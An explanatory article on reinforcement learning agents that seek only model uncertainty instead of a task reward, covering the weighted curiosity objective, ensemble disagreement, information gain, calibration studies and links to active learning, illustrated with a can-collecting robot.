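# Purely curious agents: what happens when reinforcement learning drops the task reward and seeks only model uncertainty

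## Background: agents that act without a task reward

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to behave by acting and observing what follows. Its designers normally supply a task reward (also called extrinsic reward), a number that measures how well the agent is doing the job they chose. A smaller line of research replaces the task reward with a number that the agent computes from its own models of the world, measuring the uncertainty in their predictions of what will happen next. An agent with only this reward is a purely curious agent. Researchers build such agents mainly to gather experience for tasks that nobody has specified yet. The idea also raises safety questions, because designers usually discourage unsafe behavior through the task reward, which a purely curious agent lacks.

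### States, actions and reward

A standard classroom example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its *state* is whatever matters about its situation, which here is only whether the battery is high or low. Its *actions* are to search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or recharge. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. The task reward is positive for collecting cans and negative when the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Recycling Robot in Reinforcement Learning*, which follows an exercise in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, the best policy under the basic settings is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Changing one of the transition probabilities to 0.9 makes searching best in both states. The best policy therefore depends on how actions change the state as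 well as on what the designers reward.

Agents usually maximise a sum of rewards over time, and most methods discount the later ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return from time t is

r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. At γ = 0 the agent considers only its immediate reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, so an agent with γ = 0.95 looks about 20 steps ahead. When the reward is uncertainty, the same factor governs how far the agent will go to reach something it cannot yet predict.

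Many tasks have sparse rewards, meaning that the reward is zero almost everywhere, so the agent seldom gets feedback. Researchers introduced curiosity to reinforcement learning largely to address this problem. The agent computes an *intrinsic reward* from its own models or experience, without reference to a task, and can learn from it between task rewards.

### Learning with and without a model

The can-collecting robot could learn in two ways. A *model-free* method learns directly which actions lead to high returns, for instance by estimating the return for each state-action pair and updating the estimate after each step. A *model-based* method first learns a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then uses it to plan. When observations are large, such as camera images, the model usually works on a compressed version of them. Such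 a model is called a *world model*, and an agent can practise inside it without acting in the real environment.

Suppose the office manager now wants the robot to deliver post. The model-free estimates are of little use because they were about cans, but everything the dynamics model has learned about batteries and corridors still applies. This is the main reason exploration without a task so often uses a dynamics model. Model-based methods also tend to need fewer interactions with the real environment. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that model-free methods are nonetheless far more popular because they are simpler and easier to scale.

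A purely curious agent needs a learned predictor, since without one it would have no uncertainty to measure. It can plan with that predictor, or it can treat the uncertainty as an ordinary reward and learn a policy with a model-free method.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random, which is *aleatoric* uncertainty, or because the predictor lacks data, which is *epistemic* uncertainty. Only the second kind can be removed with more data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference with two questions that have the same possible answers. The first is whether a flipped coin will land on heads or tails, for which even the best model of the coin can give only probabilities. The second is whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may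 be just as unsure about this as about the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is clear only relative to a chosen model, and it shifts when the inputs change. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin toss as an example. With full knowledge of the coin's physical state, one could predict the landing better than chance, so uncertainty that had been aleatoric would become epistemic. Similarly, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that more data on the existing features would not. The number of cans in the meeting room is noise to the robot if it cannot see the office calendar, but with the calendar it could learn to predict much of that variation.

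A curious agent should seek only epistemic uncertainty. If it sought every kind of prediction error, it could watch coin flips forever. From here on, σ denotes an estimate of epistemic uncertainty alone. Many methods obtain it by training several models and measuring how far their predictions differ.

### One objective with three regimes

Task reward and curiosity fit into a single formula. If r is the task reward and σ the epistemic uncertainty of the dynamics model at the agent's current state and action, the agent chooses the policy that maximises the sum over time of

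(r + λσ) / (1 + λ)

where λ, a number from zero upwards, sets the weight on curiosity. Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*, state the objective as an integral, because their agent acts in continuous time:

maximise ∫₀ᵀ [ r(x(s), u(s)) + λ ‖σ(x(s), u(s))‖ ] / (1 + λ) ds

Here x is the state, u the action and T the length of an episode. The bars combine the uncertainties for each component of the state into a single number. Most earlier methods work in discrete time, where the agent acts at fixed ticks and the integral becomes a sum over steps, as in *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). In continuous time, the agent must also decide when to take measurements, and its uncertainty counts along the whole path, not only at the ticks.

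Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the score finite as λ grows, because the weight on r, 1/(1 + λ), shrinks towards zero and the weight on σ approaches one. At any finite λ, the division does not change which policy scores highest, since it scales every policy's score by the same factor.

In an example with invented numbers, the same robot can spend its next trip in a corridor it has mapped, where it expects a reward of 5 with an uncertainty of 1, or in one it has never visited, where it expects a reward of 1 with an uncertainty of 3.

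| λ | Score, mapped corridor | Score, unvisited corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | mapped |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | mapped |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.33 | either |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | unvisited |
| λ → ∞ | 1 | 3 | unvisited |

Iten and colleagues distinguish three regimes. At λ = 0 the agent is *greedy*. It pursues only the task reward, and its model improves only from the data it happens to collect along the way. At finite λ above zero the agent is *balanced*, and the designers have to choose a weight. They can fix it by trial and error, let it decline over training (for example, as λ₀(1 − n/N) in episode n of N), or have an algorithm adjust it. There is no natural value because r and σ have different units, so λ = 1 does not mean that task and curiosity matter equally. As λ goes to infinity the agent ignores the task reward and acts only to reduce its uncertainty. Iten and colleagues call this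 regime *unsupervised*, and it is exactly the purely curious agent. They also prove a bound on how fast uncertainty falls in this regime and test how well the resulting models work for later tasks.

The last regime differs in kind from the second, as the example shows once the robot has explored the new corridor. Its uncertainty there drops, say to 1, the same as in the mapped corridor. At λ = 3 the scores are now 2 for the mapped corridor and 1 for the other, and the robot goes back to collecting cans. With any finite λ, however large, the task reward determines the robot's choice again once uncertainty has fallen far enough. The purely curious robot scores both corridors at 1 and has no preference between them, although one holds five times the reward of the other. If its uncertainty fell to zero everywhere, it would be indifferent among all policies.

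The example also shows why σ is an unusual reward. The value of a can stays the same from day to day, but uncertainty disappears as the agent gathers data, so the agent has to recompute its reward from an updated model after every episode. The formula applies σ to states that the agent predicts it will reach, so the agent can plan a route to states its model is uncertain about without first having to encounter a surprise by chance.

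### Exploring first and receiving the task later

The usual setting for these agents is *unsupervised reinforcement learning*, which has two phases. The agent first explores without a task reward. Its designers then choose a task and test how useful the earlier experience is for that task.

Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) standardized the procedure in *URLB*. Their agents controlled one of three simulated bodies, a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker or a robot arm. In the first phase, an agent took up to 2 million steps, storing what it observed and did, and trained its policy on an intrinsic reward. In the second phase, the experimenters kept the trained networks, emptied the store of experience, and trained the agent for 100,000 more steps with the reward for one task, such as walking or flipping. They repeated this for each of the twelve tasks, four per body, each time starting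 from the same pre-trained networks for that body. They also saved copies of the agent at 100,000, 500,000 and 1 million steps to test whether longer exploration improved the results. The benchmark included eight algorithms that differed only in their intrinsic reward. One of them, Disagreement, rewarded the uncertainty of a learned dynamics model and learned its policy by a model-free method.

In URLB, the agent mainly carries its policy from the first phase into the second, then adapts it. In the more recent experiments by Keller and colleagues, it carries over a world model, which allows a stricter test. *Zero-shot* performance is performance on a new task before the agent has practised it in the environment. The agent works out a policy inside its model, and the experimenters score the first attempt. For *few-shot* adaptation, Keller and colleagues discard the old task policy and reward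 predictor and train new ones for 5,000 updates while the world model stays fixed. The agent then practises the task for 200,000 steps with a simulated walker and 500,000 in Craftax, a survival and crafting game.

In the experiments by Keller and colleagues, "without reward" means that the task reward does not affect where the agent goes or what the world model learns. The reward can still train a separate reward predictor and task policy while the agent explores, because something has to connect the world model to the task when the agent is tested.

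Not every agent in this literature pursues model uncertainty. Keller and colleagues compare 24 intrinsic rewards and sort them into three families. Curiosity methods reward prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy methods reward visits to rarely seen states, even where the agent can already predict what will happen. Competency methods reward behaviour with reliably distinguishable outcomes. The purely curious agent belongs to the first family, but it seeks only model uncertainty, while raw prediction error also includes randomness that no model can predict, such as coin flips.

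### Curiosity as a bonus and as the only aim

Most systems that their makers call curious also have a task, and curiosity helps them find the reward. The review *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two common arrangements. In the first, called the balanced regime, the designers add the intrinsic reward to the task reward. In the second, a separate exploration policy gathers data for the task policy to learn from. That exploration policy may well be purely curious, even though the system as a whole has a task.

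Current work on language models mostly takes the first route. The prevailing method rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem, but the model tends to settle too early on a narrow range of approaches. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen attempts to add exploration to this training, most of which add a bonus to the task reward or reweight it. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) gives a bonus for answers that the model itself finds improbable, or for which its several value estimates differ, and caps the bonus in proportion to the task signal so that it cannot dominate. For agents that combine vision and language, *What You Think is What You See* (2026) reports the best results with a curiosity weight between 0.1 and 0.3, while at 0.5 curiosity distracted the agent from its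 task.

A few methods for language models drop the task reward, but they don't replace it with model uncertainty. INTUITOR, described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), trains a model only on its own certainty, which is nearly the reverse of curiosity. One variant in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) comes closer to curiosity by removing the task goal and rewarding an agent for covering checkpoints in its environment. Agents trained this way still completed more tasks than the base model.

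Dropping the task reward also removes the penalties that make an agent cautious, as the can-collecting robot shows. In the Wolfram Demonstrations Project version, setting the penalty for a rescue to zero makes searching on a low battery exactly as good as recharging, so the robot's caution came entirely from that penalty. A robot with a curiosity bonus keeps the penalty and weighs it against what there is to learn. For a purely curious robot, a flat battery matters only because it affects what the robot can still learn.

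## Disagreement between models as a measure of ignorance

A neural network trained to predict the next state makes a prediction for any state and action, even those unlike its training data, and the prediction alone does not show how much data supports it. Designers of purely curious agents therefore usually train several networks on the same problem and compare their predictions. The networks tend to agree where they have had plenty of data, but where they have had little, their predictions depend on randomness in training and tend to differ. The spread between the predictions serves as σ, the epistemic uncertainty that the agent seeks. Tests from 2026 suggest that this spread is a good guide to where a model is likely to be wrong, at least near its training data, but a poor guide to the size of the error.

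### Training the ensemble

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) introduced the method that the URLB benchmark calls Disagreement. The agent trains an ensemble of five dynamics models. Each model starts from different random weights and learns from its own random sample of the agent's experience, drawn with replacement, so some transitions appear several times and others not at all. All five models learn to minimise the same prediction error. When the observations are images, the models predict a compressed set of features instead of pixels.

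The intrinsic reward for taking action a in state x is the variance of the predictions:

r(x, a) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

Here k is the number of models, fᵢ(x, a) is the next state that model i predicts, and f̄(x, a) is the average prediction.

Suppose the can-collecting robot is about to enter a new corridor, and its five models predict that it will find 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 cans. The average is 6, the squared differences from it are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, and the variance is 8. After several trips and more training, the models predict 5.8, 5.9, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.2. The variance is now 0.02, so the reward for going back has fallen by a factor of 400.

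If the number of cans varies at random from day to day, each model learns to predict the average. The models then agree, although none can predict a particular day's count. The agent should therefore stop seeking out this corridor. Researchers test this prediction with noisy televisions.

Pathak and colleagues also tried rewarding the variance of the models' errors instead of the variance of their predictions. This did significantly worse on Atari video games because the errors can have zero variance even when the models disagree. For example, if two models predict 4 and 8 when the right answer is 6, their errors are equally large, so the variance of the errors is zero.

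The formula does not include the actual next state, so the agent can plan towards uncertain states before visiting them. The agent can also calculate directly how a small change in its action would change the reward. The idea of using disagreement to measure ignorance comes from query by committee, an older method for choosing which examples to label.

### From information gain to variance

The variance of the models' predictions is easy to compute, but a curious agent should ideally maximise information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the world. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) derives the variance measure from information gain. Its agent, Plan2Explore, learns a world model and practises exploring inside it.

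They treat the correct parameters of the model, w, as unknown and ask how much the next observation, h′, would reveal about them if the agent took action a in state s:

I(h′; w | s, a) = H(h′ | s, a) − E_w[H(h′ | w, s, a)]

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next observation. The second is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the agent knew the correct parameters, which is due to noise. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves the epistemic uncertainty.

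The ensemble then represents the range of possible parameters. Sekar and colleagues treat its members as equally probable, and assume that each prediction is a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on the member's answer, with the same fixed width for every curve. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its width, so the noise term is the same for every state and action, and the agent can ignore it. Maximising information gain then means maximising total predictive entropy.

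The total prediction is a mixture of several bell curves, and its entropy has no formula that is convenient to optimise. Since the entropy grows as the centres move apart, Sekar and colleagues use the variance of the centres instead. (They divide by k − 1 where Pathak and colleagues divide by k, which would turn the 8 in the corridor example into 10 but would not change which action scores highest.)

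This last step is an approximation that preserves the ranking of individual predictions if one replaces the mixture with a single Gaussian, as *Ready Policy One* (2020) does, because a Gaussian's entropy always rises with its variance. With the true mixture, however, an observation can provide at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information, because it can at most reveal which of the five models is right. Once the curves no longer overlap, moving them further apart increases the variance without adding information.

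With a single Gaussian, the information gain has a simple form. The total variance is the epistemic variance σₑ² plus the noise variance σₙ², and subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

information gain = ½ log₂(1 + σₑ²/σₙ²) bits

The same disagreement between models can therefore correspond to very different amounts of information, even though a reward based only on the variance between their predictions would be the same. If the epistemic variance is 1 and the noise variance is also 1, an observation provides 0.5 bits of information. If the noise variance is only 0.01, it provides about 3.3 bits, and the agent would need 100 observations in the noisier case to reduce its uncertainty as much.

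Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, use the logarithmic form as the reward in their algorithm OPAX. They sum it over every step and state component, and prove that the total is an upper bound on the information a trajectory can reveal about the dynamics. The total can overestimate this information because it takes each step's uncertainty from the model as it stood before the episode. A robot that passes the same unfamiliar doorway ten times in one episode earns the reward ten times, though the later passes teach it less. *MaxInfoRL* (2024) also uses the upper bound as its practical reward.

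The logarithm can change the choice of route even when the noise is the same everywhere. For example, with a noise variance of 1, one two-step route might have epistemic variances of 8 and 0, and another 3 and 3. The first route scores higher on plain variance, by 8 to 6, but the second scores higher on the logarithmic form, by 2 bits to about 1.6, because the logarithm gives diminishing credit for very large disagreement in one place.

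### Seeking uncertainty and reducing it

Some papers describe these agents as maximising uncertainty, others as minimising it. Both descriptions are correct, because the policy directs the agent to states where the models disagree, and training the models on data from those states then reduces the disagreement.

In Plan2Explore the two processes alternate:

1. The agent trains its world model on all the experience it has collected.
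2. It trains the ensemble on the same experience.
3. It trains its exploration policy inside the world model, with disagreement as the reward.
4. It follows that policy in the environment and adds what it observes to its experience.

The policy earns reward for reaching uncertain states, not for reducing the uncertainty. The uncertainty falls because the designers included the first two steps. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius, 2022) describes the same cycle and adds that disagreement should shrink with more data only if the models have enough capacity to learn what the data show. Otherwise, the reward for a state can persist after the agent has seen it many times.

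### Agents that minimise surprise

Another family of agents without a task reward does nearly the opposite by minimizing surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. SMiRL, which Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) discuss in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, fits a probability model to the states the agent has visited during an episode. It then rewards the agent for reaching states to which the model assigns high probability, and therefore low surprise.

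An agent that minimises surprise can learn useful behaviour in a world that keeps changing by itself, because it has to act to keep things stable. In a quiet world it may do nothing. Researchers call this the dark-room problem, since such an agent could sit in a dark room forever. Furutanpey and Dustdar illustrate both cases with small grid worlds. In one, the agent catches butterflies that move at random, which suits surprise minimisation. The other is a maze with a single exit, where a surprise minimiser can do no better than stand still.

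Three imaginary rooms illustrate the difference from curiosity most clearly. The first is empty, the second has a machine that flips a fair coin, and the third has an untried switch that turns on either a red light or a green one. The switch always produces the same colour, but as far as the agent can tell, red and green are equally likely.

| Room | Total uncertainty | Noise | Reward for low surprise | Reward for high surprise | Information gain |
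|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin machine | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Untried switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that minimises surprise goes to the empty room. An agent that seeks surprise has no preference between the coin and the switch. An agent that seeks information gain chooses the switch, and after trying it once has nothing left to learn in any room.

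Furutanpey and Dustdar propose combining the two motives by rewarding information gain minus λ times the noise (this λ is unrelated to the weight on curiosity in the earlier objective). Their agent would try the switch first. Once it had learned what the switch does, it would avoid the coin machine, because the rooms would then differ only in noise. A purely curious agent has no preference for less noisy rooms.

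### How well disagreement tracks real error

This approach depends on disagreement being a fair estimate of ignorance. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that it need not be. In one example, a hidden coin determines which of two answers is usually right at a certain place, but all the data come from somewhere else, where the coin has no effect. The best available prediction for that place is therefore fifty-fifty. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, and the members all converged on that prediction. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368 nats. A few observations at the right place would remove most of that uncertainty, but an agent guided by the ensemble's disagreement would have almost no incentive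 to go there.

This collapse occurs when training determines a single best predictor, as it can for networks trained across many related problems. A robot's dynamics models, trained on one set of experience, are closer to Young's other case, in which many different networks fit the data equally well. For linear models, Young shows that the disagreement at an input x is α²‖Px‖², where Px is the part of x that the data do not cover and α is the scale of the random initial weights. Doubling α therefore quadruples the disagreement, even with the same data. The correct Bayesian uncertainty is τ²‖Px‖², where τ is the scale expected for the true weights before seeing the data.

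Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure instead of epistemic uncertainty. In the linear case, this is less of a problem for a purely curious agent, because the ensemble's disagreement is wrong by the same factor, (α/τ)², at every input, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The factor matters when designers compare disagreement with another quantity, such as the noise variance in the logarithmic form or a task reward.

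Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found a similar pattern in a released world model of a four-legged robot. Its developers use disagreement as a penalty, to keep the policy away from uncertain states, but they compute it much as a curious agent would. Over imagined sequences of up to 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and the model's actual errors was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the two put every prediction in the same order. The model may have been trained on the recordings used in this test, but Singh also trained similar models and tested them on episodes they had not seen. There too, disagreement ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead did.

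The disagreement was far too small. If it were well calibrated, about 68% of errors would fall within one standard deviation, but only 16% did for predictions one step ahead, and 4.6% over 100 steps. The ensemble's design is partly responsible. Its five members share 89% of their parameters, and the program feeds all of them the average prediction at every imagined step, so their imagined trajectories cannot diverge. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the 100-step figure rose to 33%. The disagreement among fully separate networks was closer to the right size but still too small. These results come from one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train any policies, so they don't show how the errors would affect an agent.

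The distinction between order and size also matters for the theory. Sukhija and colleagues call a model calibrated if, with high probability, its error is at most β times its estimated uncertainty, for some known β. A larger β can compensate for an ensemble that is overconfident by a constant factor, but not for one whose members all make the same wrong prediction, because the estimated uncertainty is then zero and so is any multiple of it.

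Far from the training data, where a curious agent tries to go, disagreement may fail even to rank predictions by their error. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tested an ensemble of five world models on a simulated running robot. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when a policy trained for the task chose the robot's actions, but 0.027 when the actions were random, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The second figure may exaggerate the problem for curious agents, because Vakalis tested fixed models, while a curious agent keeps retraining its models at the edge of what it has seen.

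Disagreement did better in two other families of world model, with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 across familiar and unfamiliar situations. Adding a measure of distance from the training data helped slightly in the first family but made the ranking slightly worse in the other two, so Vakalis recommends disagreement alone as the default.

Disagreement can also be a poor guide to error over long plans. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model used in Dreamer, a widely used agent on which Plan2Explore is built. They started imagined sequences of 50 steps from familiar and unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks, and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's under the same actions. From unfamiliar states, disagreement began high and quickly fell to the level for familiar ones, while the error in position kept growing.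 The imagined sequences seemed to drift back towards situations that the model had seen often, where the ensemble agreed. By contrast, an ensemble that predicted joint positions and speeds directly became unstable after an unfamiliar start, and its disagreement stayed high.

Berger and colleagues report the drift but do not formally explain its cause. If the drift is common, an agent that plans inside such a model will underrate unfamiliar places that take many steps to reach. Disagreement would still be useful for the next few steps, since Berger and colleagues found it informative locally.

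The design of the models also affects where they disagree, and so partly determines what the agent will be curious about. Sancaktar and colleagues compared two ensembles in a simulated playground where an agent could push objects around. One used graph neural networks, which represent each object separately along with its effects on the others. After 25 rounds of training, its disagreement was concentrated around the objects. The other used ordinary networks. It needed more than 100 rounds to give useful estimates, and it also showed high uncertainty at the walls.

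### Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks

The main alternatives to ensembles start from an explicit prior, which specifies which dynamics are plausible before any data arrive. A *Gaussian process* puts a prior on functions and uses the data to compute a mean and a variance for every input. With the usual choices of prior, the variance is small near the data and grows away from them. Sukhija and colleagues rely on Gaussian processes for their strongest theoretical results because these models are calibrated for a wide class of functions. Gaussian processes still depend on a suitable prior, and exact computation takes time that grows with the cube of the number of data points.

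*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that rewards based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of the dynamics. To make such rewards practical, the paper considers approximate Gaussian processes, deep ensembles and deep kernels. A deep kernel uses a neural network to transform the inputs before a Gaussian process makes the prediction.

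A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a probability distribution over each of its weights instead of a single value. VIME, an exploration method from 2016, used one to estimate information gain directly. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) attributes VIME's weak performance to the difficulty of computing the reduction in uncertainty accurately. Pathak and colleagues tried dropout, an approximation that needs less computation and randomly switches off parts of a network to produce varied predictions. It did worse than their ensemble on Atari games that sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random.

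Ratzlaff, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration*, object that an ensemble built from random starting weights and resampled data may not be a fair sample of the models that fit the evidence. They instead train a generator, a network that outputs the weights of other networks, so the agent can draw any number of dynamics models. In their three exploration tasks, this method used data more efficiently than ensembles did. Young notes that earlier work proposed another remedy, drawing each ensemble member's starting weights from the prior and anchoring its training to them.

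Furutanpey and Dustdar also stopped using ensemble variance, but because it had collapsed to about 10⁻⁷ in their ensemble, which predicts future returns rather than next states. Their agent instead estimates information gain from how often it has tried each action in each state.

Most designers have nonetheless kept using ensembles of dynamics models. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (2025) uses one to explore with soft robots. Its members' predictions are expected to converge as data accumulate, just as the variance of a Gaussian process shrinks. The survey from 2022 identifies the computation needed to train several models as the main drawback. Plan2Explore keeps this computation low by attaching five small predictors to one shared world model. Singh's results suggest a limitation of this design, since predictors that all read the same compressed state cannot disagree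 about anything the compression has left out.

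## Active learning when the learner must travel to its data

Query by committee, the source of the disagreement reward, belongs to *active learning*, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses its own training examples. The learner usually has a large pool of unlabelled examples, such as news headlines, and a person who can label any of them, though each label takes time or money. A purely curious agent also aims to learn as much as possible from few observations, but it must reach a state before it can observe what happens there. An observation that would be the best choice in a pool may therefore be a poor choice if the agent is ten steps away from it.

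### Choosing from a pool

Most of this work goes back to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) considered experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision. The experimenter describes what they already know as a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ. An experiment x with outcome y then provides, on average, this much information:

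H(θ | D) − E_y[H(θ | y, x, D)]

D is the data so far and H is entropy, so the formula gives the expected fall in uncertainty about the parameters. *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010) reports that statisticians now use the measure widely, including to design experiments.

A simpler rule is *uncertainty sampling*, in which the learner requests labels for the examples its classifier is least sure of. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, tested it on a pool of 319,463 newswire headlines. They trained a separate classifier for each of ten topics, the rarest of which covered about 1 headline in 1,500, so a random sample would contain almost no positive examples. Each classifier started from three positive examples. In every round, it estimated the probability that each headline belonged to the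 topic and received labels for four headlines with probabilities close to 0.5. Uncertainty sampling needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Lewis and Gale acknowledge that a single classifier tends to underestimate its uncertainty.

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) trains several learners on the same data and chooses an example that half of them classify as positive and half as negative. The paper illustrates this with a guessing game, in which the learner looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by asking whether a given number is too high or too low. The committee members are random guesses that fit the answers so far. A question that splits a large committee evenly also cuts the remaining interval roughly in half, so it provides close to one bit, the most that a yes-or-no answer can give. Ten perfect halvings leave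 an interval of width 1/1024, while ten random questions leave one of width 1/6 on average, because more and more of them fall outside the remaining interval.

In *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) proved a more general result for committees of two. If the information from each query stays above some positive minimum, the prediction error falls exponentially with the number of queries. These early results assume noise-free data, which Lewis and Gale considered a problem for real tasks.

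Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, returned to Lindley's measure, which also works with noise but is hard to compute. With 1,000 candidates and two possible labels, the learner would have to update its beliefs 2,000 times, once for each label it might receive, and compute an entropy over all its parameters each time. Houlsby and colleagues use an equivalent form that needs only the current beliefs:

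H(y | x, D) − E_θ[H(y | x, θ)]

Plan2Explore's derivation starts from the same expression, with the next observation in place of the label. Houlsby and colleagues call their criterion Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It selects examples for which the overall prediction is uncertain although each plausible model is confident. In the following invented case, the learner considers two models equally likely:

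| Headline | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Total uncertainty | Uncertainty within models | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Disputed | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.99 bits | 0.45 bits | 0.54 bits |

Uncertainty sampling based on the average picks the ambiguous headline, although its label cannot show which model is better. BALD picks the disputed one.

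Two weaknesses of BALD carry over to curious agents. David MacKay warns in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) that such criteria assume the right hypothesis is among those the learner considers. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues object that BALD ignores which inputs the learner will later have to make predictions about, so it can favour data of little relevance. They propose measuring information about those predictions instead. A purely curious agent cannot easily adopt this remedy because its future tasks are not yet specified.

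All these methods are greedy, meaning they choose the best next example without planning later ones. Finding the best set of examples is generally intractable, but Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that greedy selection can come close to the best possible result. A greedy learner choosing from a pool loses little by passing over an example, because that example is still available in the next round.

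### When each choice changes the next

Cohn (1994), in *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, asked how a learner should act when its only goal is to learn, and distinguished two kinds of constraint. *Static* constraints leave the same choices available whatever the learner has done before, while under *dynamic* constraints each choice changes what it can choose next. A vehicle that maps buried waste, for example, faces dynamic constraints because it can take its next measurement only close to the last one.

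The vehicle's designers can at least plan its route beforehand, because they know how it moves. A purely curious agent, like a robot arm learning how its motors affect its joints, cannot plan its experiments this way. The experiments it can perform depend on its next state, which it is still learning to predict.

Cohn tested these cases on a simulated two-joint arm, choosing at each step the action that should most reduce the variance of a neural network's predictions. The network learned to predict the position of the arm's tip. When each joint could turn only a limited amount per step, the method did almost as well as the best hand-designed path and far better than random movement. Cohn estimated that matching 100 chosen examples would take about 3,380 random ones. When the arm could jump to any position, the benefit was much less clear. The error levelled off early, apparently because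 the method reduces only variance and not systematic error.

The harder problem was learning how the motors move the arm. Chosen actions again beat random ones by a wide margin, but only after a number of steps. Cohn attributes the delay to the early model being too inaccurate to show where it was uncertain, and suggests exploring at random until the estimates become reliable.

Cohn also tried optimising whole trajectories instead of single steps, and found no measurable improvement on average. This is evidence against the need for planning, but a two-jointed arm can reach most of its positions within a few steps. Planning should matter more when the agent must pass through familiar states to reach new ones.

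Suppose the can-collecting robot has enough charge for one trip. It is mildly uncertain about the room next door, which is worth 1, and very uncertain about a storeroom, which is worth 5. The storeroom is ten steps away along a corridor where the robot has nothing left to learn. A learner choosing from a pool would choose the storeroom. With one-step selection, the robot compares only what it can reach with its next action, so it goes to the room next door.

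A planning robot discounts the storeroom for the ten steps it takes to get there:

- with a discount factor of 0.9, the storeroom is worth 5 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.74, so the robot travels;
- with a discount factor of 0.8, it is worth 5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.54, so the robot stays near.

The two options are equally valuable at a discount factor of about 0.85. A purely curious agent can therefore miss a large gap in its knowledge because of its discount factor, an ordinary setting unrelated to curiosity.

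If the robot can recharge and make more trips, the result changes. At a discount factor of 0.8, it explores the room next door first. Once its uncertainty there has dropped to, say, 0.1, the storeroom's value of 0.54 is larger, so the robot goes there. With one-step selection, the robot may never reach the storeroom, because when everything nearby is familiar, all its next actions score about the same and the scores don't favour the corridor.

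These values also hold only if the robot knows the way. Suppose its dynamics model is right about each step with probability 0.95, and one wrong step makes it miss the storeroom. It then arrives with probability 0.60, and the trip is worth only 1.04 at a discount factor of 0.9. The robot may do better to learn how it moves before it makes long trips.

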